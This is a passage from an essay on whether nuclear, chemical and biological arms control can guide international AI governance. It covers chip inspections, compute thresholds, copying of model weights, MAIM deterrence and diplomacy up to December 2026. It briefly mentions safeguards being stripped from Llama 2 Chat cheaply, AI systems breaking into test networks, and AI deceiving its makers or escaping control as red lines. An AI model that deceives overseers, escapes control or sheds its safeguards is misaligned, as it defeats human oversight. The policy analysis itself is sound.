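Sastry and colleagues admit that the comparison is inexact. A chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant. Nuclear inspectors also monitor enrichment plants, so the revised comparison still supports inspecting data centres. But the trained model then corresponds to the enriched uranium, and nobody can weigh a model or put a seal on every copy.

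Baker thinks inspecting chips could become about as manageable as inspecting nuclear sites if people prepare for it. Engineers would have to find a secure way to check what chips are doing without exposing a company's code or data. Governments would have to start a small inspection system they could expand later, as they did with nuclear inspections, which at first covered only research reactors. States might resist telling rivals where their data centres are, but Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

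*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, includes a fallback in case the technology for monitoring how chips are used isn't ready. If inspectors can't tell whether chips are being used for banned training, the owner must switch them off and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. This would work with today's tools, but the owner would lose every legitimate use of the chips, so few would agree to it unless they were already badly frightened.

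### Civilian uses and the quarrel over chip sales

Soon after the CAIS statement, Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis rejected the nuclear model in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), published by the think tank Chatham House. They argued that bomb materials leave measurable traces while AI is intangible, so safeguards like the IAEA's would not work. AI software is intangible, but it runs on physical chips in data centres. Inspectors can still learn much less from chips than from uranium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that chips emit no radiation, which makes them harder to detect at a border. Nor can a dust sample show what a chip was computing last month.

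Inspectors would also have trouble telling good uses of AI from bad ones. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, point out that a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so an inspector who finds bomb-grade uranium has found something suspicious. AI has no such threshold, because a system that helps chemists design drugs might also help a terrorist design a nerve agent.

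But inspection is possible despite vast civilian use. Many industrial chemicals are used to make both ordinary products and chemical weapons, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, visit commercial plants that handle them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats that convention and the nuclear regime as the strongest precedents for AI. Chemical inspectors can test what is in a tank, but AI inspectors would need the privacy-preserving method of checking computations that Baker wants engineers to develop.

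In January 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared letting Nvidia sell AI chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, later told a Stanford class that the analogy was "stupid". Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons* quotes him saying that a billion people have Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and that he recommends them to his family but wouldn't recommend atomic bombs.

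Each man's company stands to gain from his view. Nvidia makes money from chip sales, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use the chips. Yet Nvidia is also a major investor in Anthropic, so Amodei was attacking one of his own backers. Huang is right that a chip isn't a bomb, but his billion users mostly own one or two processors for games or office work, which nobody proposes to inspect. A large sale of chips to China is more like a sale of centrifuges, which can make fuel for power stations or for bombs.

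In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn doubt that chip controls can last. They argue that smugglers already get advanced chips into China and that Chinese firms may in time learn to make their own. They also argue that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance, so a country that can't get the best chips can still gain a great deal from slightly worse ones.

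Horowitz and Kahn nevertheless accept that export controls gain time, and Sastry and colleagues say that controls on compute may delay the spread of a capability without preventing it. The two sides therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. The important question is how long the delay would last, which depends heavily on how fast developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

### How far a compute threshold slips

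Treaty drafters often propose a compute threshold, a number of operations above which training a model needs permission. But better algorithms and data keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, compares three estimates of how long this requirement takes to halve, all between six and eight months.

Even at the slowest of these rates, eight months per halving, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to one-eighth in two years. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training that used more than 10^26 operations. Sastry and colleagues estimated that renting that much compute would cost at least $100 million. Two years later, a developer could reach the same capability for about $12.5 million at the same prices, without having to report it.

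Other estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) reports that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, suggests in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that the annual fall might be 60-fold.

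| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Share still needed after two years | Operations needed, starting from 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times (halving every eight months) | 1/8 | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| 10 times | 1/100 | 10^24 |
| 60 times | 1/3,600 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

The minimum amount of material needed for a bomb doesn't change in this way. Better centrifuges have made enrichment cheaper, and a skilled designer can use less plutonium than a beginner, but the physics that sets the minimum stays the same. The IAEA's critics want it to correct its figures once, by a factor of eight, whereas an AI regulator would have to make a correction that large every two years, even on the slow estimate.

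Better methods may help a small group working below the threshold less than the table suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes in method that help more as developers use more compute. A treaty that stopped the growth of compute might therefore also slow the improvement in methods that would otherwise weaken the treaty.

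Sastry and colleagues also point out that the most capable models will still need huge amounts of compute, so inspectors could keep monitoring the leading developers. That is enough for managing a race for the lead, but it is less reassuring about a model that can help someone make a plague, because that ability is just as dangerous after better models have appeared.

Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but each cut would bring more and smaller groups of chips under inspection. Barnett, who works at MIRI, warns in *The Closing Window* (2026) that the system would fail if one consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to verify AI agreements, does not cover consumer cards. Barnett concludes that governments would also have to restrict research on making AI more efficient. This might involve tracking and interviewing researchers,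 which the IAEA has never needed the power to do with physicists.

### Copying the finished model

Compute controls work best before a model exists. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models (the numbers that make up a trained model) take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If a state said it had deleted a dangerous model, inspectors would have no good way to know whether it had kept a copy.

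Anyone who downloads a model's weights skips the expensive stage of training it. Nuclear technology has no equivalent, because someone who steals a bomb design still has to obtain the plutonium. The model's safety training offers little protection. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who used one GPU and $200 to remove the safeguards from Llama 2 Chat, a model that Meta had released openly.

By late 2026, the best models that anyone can download were close behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated that the leading one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind. In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). If that gap holds, by about the middle of 2027 anyone will be able to download a model as good at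 hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra. Inspecting the leading laboratories would therefore give the world only a few months to prepare, unless governments also restricted the release of model weights.

### What biology has tried

A trained model is more like a pathogen than like plutonium. Models and pathogens are both easy to copy and hide, and researchers need them for useful work. But training a frontier model requires a site that is much easier to find than a biological laboratory. Attempts to control pathogens are therefore most relevant to AI once a model exists, or where compute is no longer a barrier to making one.

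In 1974, leading biologists called for a voluntary pause in some experiments that joined DNA from different species, because they feared creating a dangerous new microbe. About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume the experiments with precautions that matched the risk of each one, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into rules for the research it funded. It relaxed the rules over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

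Asilomar shows that researchers can stop, agree on rules and start again within a couple of years. But most of those biologists worked at universities on government grants, and none of them stood to lose a market worth billions by waiting. AI developers could copy the precautions more easily than the pause. For example, leaving the most dangerous biology out of a model's training data would be roughly equivalent to the biologists' use of weakened bacteria.

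The American government has relied on its grants to control gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, so its rules have largely missed privately funded work. In 2011, two teams announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The government stopped funding some gain-of-function research in 2014 and resumed in 2017 with a special review of the riskiest proposals, but the reviewers saw only a handful of projects. In May 2025, President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written stricter rules. He also asked for a plan to cover privately funded work.

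Klyman and Piliero want AI companies to do similar risk assessments in secure facilities before they release a model. This suits AI because the review can happen while there is only one copy of the model to protect. But a government can't threaten to withdraw grants from companies that don't need them, so it would have to make the review a legal requirement. It would also have to say in advance which training runs are dangerous, and biologists still disagree about where to draw the equivalent line for viruses.

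Klyman and Piliero also suggest the BWC as a possible model for international control of AI, but its history is discouraging. The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Negotiators later spent years on a system of inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that the inspections would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk.

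The Biological Weapons Convention helped make biological weapons shameful, and no government now openly claims to have them. A similar ban might stop states from boasting about certain kinds of AI, but it would do less to stop them from building it, because advanced AI is far more useful to an army or an economy than anthrax. The Soviet Union cheated on the convention to get a weapon that many generals thought impractical. States would be much more tempted to cheat on an AI treaty without inspections.

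The World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement mainly covers preparing for and responding to outbreaks. WHO's members adopted it in May 2025, without the United States, which had announced it was leaving the organization. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and in return participating manufacturers would set aside about a fifth of their vaccines, tests and treatments for WHO to distribute during a pandemic. The agreement is not yet in force. Countries can sign it only after they adopt an annex with the detailed rules for this exchange, and 60 must then ratify it. The agreement gives WHO no power to order lockdowns or change national laws.

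Under an AI version of this bargain, countries and companies would report dangerous incidents quickly and get early access to defences, such as software fixes, in return. It could start without anyone counting chips, and it would still be useful after a dangerous model had leaked. But a vaccine can arrive months into a pandemic and still save millions of lives, while an AI system that can break into a well-defended network may leave defenders much less time.

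## Whether rival states would agree

Inspections, chip controls and shared warnings depend on consent from governments that distrust one another. Researchers who ask whether rivals would consent often look to nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language studies that use a nuclear case or theory to make recommendations about AI. The studies address how to govern a technology in its early years, how to manage rivalry between states, what international institutions to build, and how to regulate safety at home.

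Hatz's review found that nuclear history can help even where the technologies differ. Strategists can draw on it for concepts such as deterrence, learn what has failed, and use it to make bold proposals easier to discuss. But the review left out work that discussed the comparison without examining a nuclear case or recommending anything, so it had little chance of capturing the views of many people who think the comparison is worthless. The review is better evidence of how researchers use nuclear history than of whether using it leads to good policy.

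### The Baruch Plan

The United States made the boldest nuclear proposal while it was the only country with the bomb. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, advised by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspections alone could not prevent an arms race. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's fissile raw materials and run every nuclear activity with a military use. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that none would be helpless if the scheme collapsed. According to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory, the committee relied more on openness and cooperation than on punishment.

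President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch toughened it. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Joshua Williams, Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a rival plan. The table is based on *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021).

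| Question | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| What happens first? | A survey of Soviet nuclear resources | A ban on atomic weapons |
| When does the United States give up its bombs? | In a late stage | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Who runs dangerous nuclear work? | An international authority | States, with UN committees to share information and check compliance |
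| Who punishes violators? | The UN, with no Security Council veto | Each state, under its own laws, with the veto kept |

In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and the combined American and Soviet arsenals grew from fewer than 20 warheads in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

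Boudreaux and colleagues at the research organisation RAND concluded in 2025 that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The order of the steps supports this, because the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium and its progress first, while the United States kept its bombs and could still walk away. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only these two things to bargain with, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to go ahead.

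The unfair terms gave Moscow a good reason to refuse, but Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that fairer ones would have saved the plan. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors, and many American officials supported international control only if the United States gave up nothing. Better drafting could not have solved the inspection problem either, because a search thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it which Soviet sites to bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own weapon.

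An AI agreement would raise the same question of who reveals what first. A map of China's data centres would help inspectors, but it would also help anyone who wanted to sabotage the centres. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that a bargain might have been easier to find in 1946 if the two sides had been equal in military power, but only one had the bomb. In this respect, conditions are better for an AI agreement, because China's best downloadable model is only months behind the best American models on sale.

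### The non-proliferation bargain

Negotiators succeeded two decades later by asking much less of the great powers. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, the United States and the Soviet Union formed a tacit partnership to stop more countries from getting the bomb, and serious negotiations began in 1965. In the NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, states with nuclear weapons promised not to share them, while the others promised not to acquire any and accepted IAEA safeguards. In return, the states without weapons got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear states would negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

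Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The treaty set no date by which either had to disarm, so it is a poor model for a mutual halt to superintelligence. It is a better model for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, whom the United States and China both have reason to fear.

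Even this narrower bargain would be harder to reach for AI. Participants at a Federation of American Scientists roundtable (2026) pointed out that states developed nuclear technology and controlled it tightly, whereas private companies drive AI development. The two governments would have to stop their own companies from releasing dangerous models freely before they could keep those models from others. Countries outside the agreement would also resent it, as many resent the NPT.

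The superpowers first limited their own arsenals in the SALT agreements of the 1970s, which ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* cites as evidence that bitter rivals can cooperate. By then each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite. Satellite images can also show where a data centre is, but not what it is computing.

### Whether AI needs a Hiroshima

According to several of the studies Hatz reviewed, there is no shared sense of danger about AI like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. Diplomats in 1946 had seen what an atomic bomb did to a city. By the end of 2026, AI had led to some alarming hacks and resignations, but nothing close to that destruction.

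Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, warns in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that this story is too simple, because governments took more than a decade after the war to set up an international nuclear authority, and several leading figures of the time thought they could not stop the bomb from spreading. When President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953, he also wanted to draw attention away from the military atom and to shape the post-war order.

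Hiroshima also led the Soviet Union to speed up its bomb project. A devastating AI cyberattack might have a similar effect, because it would show every government how useful AI was as a weapon. An accident in which an AI system escaped its makers' control would be more likely to bring rivals together, since none could hope to gain by repeating it.

### Talking first or racing

In October 2023, Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated arms limits with Moscow, and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison urged Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to begin talks on AI without waiting for a disaster. Their Foreign Affairs article, *The Path to AI Arms Control*, proposed starting with the two leading AI powers and making wider international arrangements later. They thought nuclear history offered useful experience but not a blueprint, partly because companies lead AI development and partly because it moves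 so fast. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no agreement. Starting with talks avoids Baruch's mistake of presenting a rival with a finished plan, but it does not slow AI development in the meantime.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took a different lesson from the 1940s. In *Situational Awareness*, his June 2024 essay series, he predicted that the American government would take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He argued that a clear lead over China would give the United States time to make the technology safe and the strength to offer other countries a deal. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work.

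Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue against a US Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. They say that satellites would easily spot it, that many of its best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, and that Beijing would attack it before accepting permanent inferiority. They also fear that a race would make officials less cautious. Before the first nuclear test, Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, but officials who feared losing to a rival might accept a chance of more than one in ten of losing control of AI.

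The history of the Manhattan Project weakens the case for racing. Germany, the rival its scientists feared, never got far with a bomb, while Soviet spies infiltrated the project. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose study Hatz includes, concluded that even security as tight as that at Los Alamos would leave competitors close behind, giving the leader little time for safety work. If he is right, an American lead might never provide the time that Aschenbrenner wants from it.

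### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang borrow a different nuclear idea, mutual assured destruction, under which neither superpower dared to launch because the other would have launched back. Under their version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), no state would dare to bid for superintelligence because its rivals would wreck the project first. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky had already proposed in 2023 that countries in a moratorium be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. MAIM relies on the same threat but does not require a treaty first.

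Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states hold back from dangerous AI projects because their rivals can see such projects, can sabotage them and will credibly threaten to do so. They say this already describes relations between the AI powers.

Rival states probably can't see enough of each other's AI development for deterrence to work. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers with a strong model built cheaply. A state with poor information might let its rival win or attack a harmless cloud-computing project.

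Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that most projections allow months or years between the full automation of AI research and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to react. Poor visibility is a danger in any race, but it also makes MAIM's threat much less useful, because a state that can't see its rival's progress doesn't know when to carry the threat out.

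Sabotage looks easier. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that starts with spying, then moves to covert tampering with training, open cyberattacks on power and cooling, and missile strikes and wider hostilities. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier projects have lax security, depend on fragile supply chains, and need huge data centres that are hard to bury.

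Companies can fix lax security, however. If they did, rival states could threaten only missile strikes, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues also want laboratories to guard their model weights against terrorists. It is hard to see how a company could do that well while remaining vulnerable to a rival superpower's hackers.

The threat must also be believable. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. An AI project can grow gradually, with no single step that seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the line at large numbers of AI systems designing their successors with no human involvement. They also argue that vague lines can work, since no rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack even though nobody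 knows exactly how the United States would respond. But research can be automated by degrees, so it would be harder to tell when a rival had crossed that line than to notice a blackout.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but the example isn't encouraging. Unlike China, which has hundreds of nuclear weapons, Iran had none with which to retaliate. The bombing also left inspectors unable to track Iran's enriched uranium, which is a bad result for any scheme that needs rivals to keep monitoring each other.

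Even a believable threat might not make a state hold back. Rehman and colleagues argue that a government loses about as much by giving up its project as by having rivals destroy it, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would still be useful because a racing state would have to spend money on defences, might avoid the riskiest methods, and would have a reason to accept inspections. They hope the standoff would last some years, until states could agree on something more stable. This claim is more modest and more plausible than saying that no state would dare to try, but it makes MAIM a way to reach an agreement rather than a replacement for one.

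Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates the odds for a version of deterrence in which the United States leads and China does the sabotage. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, there is a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Together, these figures imply about a 25% chance that China attacks and the United States backs down, and a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not. They are one analyst's guesses, but anyone who finds them reasonable should worry about a strategy that fails in this way about two-thirds as often as it works.

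Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that MAIM draws the wrong lesson from the Cold War. Peace then depended on neither side being able to win by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on the threat of striking first. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, while the United States disperses and protects its data centres and prepares society for AI disasters. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also argue that stability should rest on resilience.

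Mazarr's proposal assumes that AI will improve gradually and unevenly, so that nobody gains a sudden, decisive advantage. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect the same. The proposal is weaker against a rival that loses control of its own AI, because well-protected data centres would be harder for anyone else to shut down.

### The International Dialogues and Pugwash

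Scientists from the rival countries have agreed more readily than their governments on what to forbid. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023, bring together prominent Western and Chinese researchers, including Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, deceive its makers, help build weapons of mass destruction or autonomously carry out damaging cyberattacks. In Venice that September, they asked governments to prepare together for AI emergencies and to fund research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for red lines that outsiders could check.

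These statements are not binding. By December 2026, OpenAI's models were breaking into a hardened test network without human help, which comes close to crossing one of the Beijing red lines, and no agreement required anyone to respond.

Supporters compare the Dialogues with the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists began discussing nuclear weapons in private in 1957. In 1962, some of these scientists proposed using sealed, automatic seismic stations to detect underground tests. Their governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow in addition to the stations, so the 1963 test ban covered only the atmosphere, space and the sea, where each side could detect tests from outside the other's territory.

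Like Pugwash, the Dialogues give experts from hostile countries a place to work out a common view. But many Pugwash scientists had worked on weapons or advised their governments, whereas much of the knowledge about frontier AI is held by companies, and professors can't make commitments on their behalf. If the test ban is a guide, states will first agree to ban what they can already detect, and AI researchers don't yet have an equivalent of the seismometers used to detect nuclear tests.

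### Diplomacy up to December 2026

In June 2023, Guterres backed an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but said that only member states could create it. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of his advisory body, recommended an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a fund to help poorer countries, among other things, but did not ask states to create such an agency. It added that states might need an institution that could monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and concentrated.

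The UN has now set up the scientific panel and held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the meeting, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, where the panel released a preliminary report with evidence of human rights violations, harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions. Guterres announced a child safety pledge, a fund and other initiatives. So far the UN has built something closer to the climate panel than to the IAEA, and much of its attention has gone to present harms.

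Guterres wanted more before his term ended in December. In September he warned that isolated voluntary pauses would not work if nobody could verify them (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, he asked states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risk with "independent and credible oversight". The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for frontier AI and common methods of verifying risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He could only advise his successor, whom states had not yet chosen, to pursue the framework.

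The US government has preferred to leave AI safety to the companies. In September 2026 President Trump hosted American technology executives who agreed to a voluntary code of conduct, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk called for a slowdown that month, while Huang and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted to press on. China has little reason to slow down in return for a voluntary American code, because the code gives it nothing it can check.

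The American government has also opposed international control in principle. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to govern AI centrally. NIPP, an American security think tank, describes the government as publicly committed to winning the AI race.

China talks more about cooperation. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, presented a global action plan for AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Like Eisenhower's offer in 1953, the proposal is also a bid for leadership, and China is still competing for the lead in AI. Supporting a new organisation is much easier for China than letting American inspectors into its data centres.

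Britain has since tried to find terms that both might accept. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He plans to pursue it through Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The United States and China are both members, so each will have to say whether "independent checks" may include checks by foreigners.
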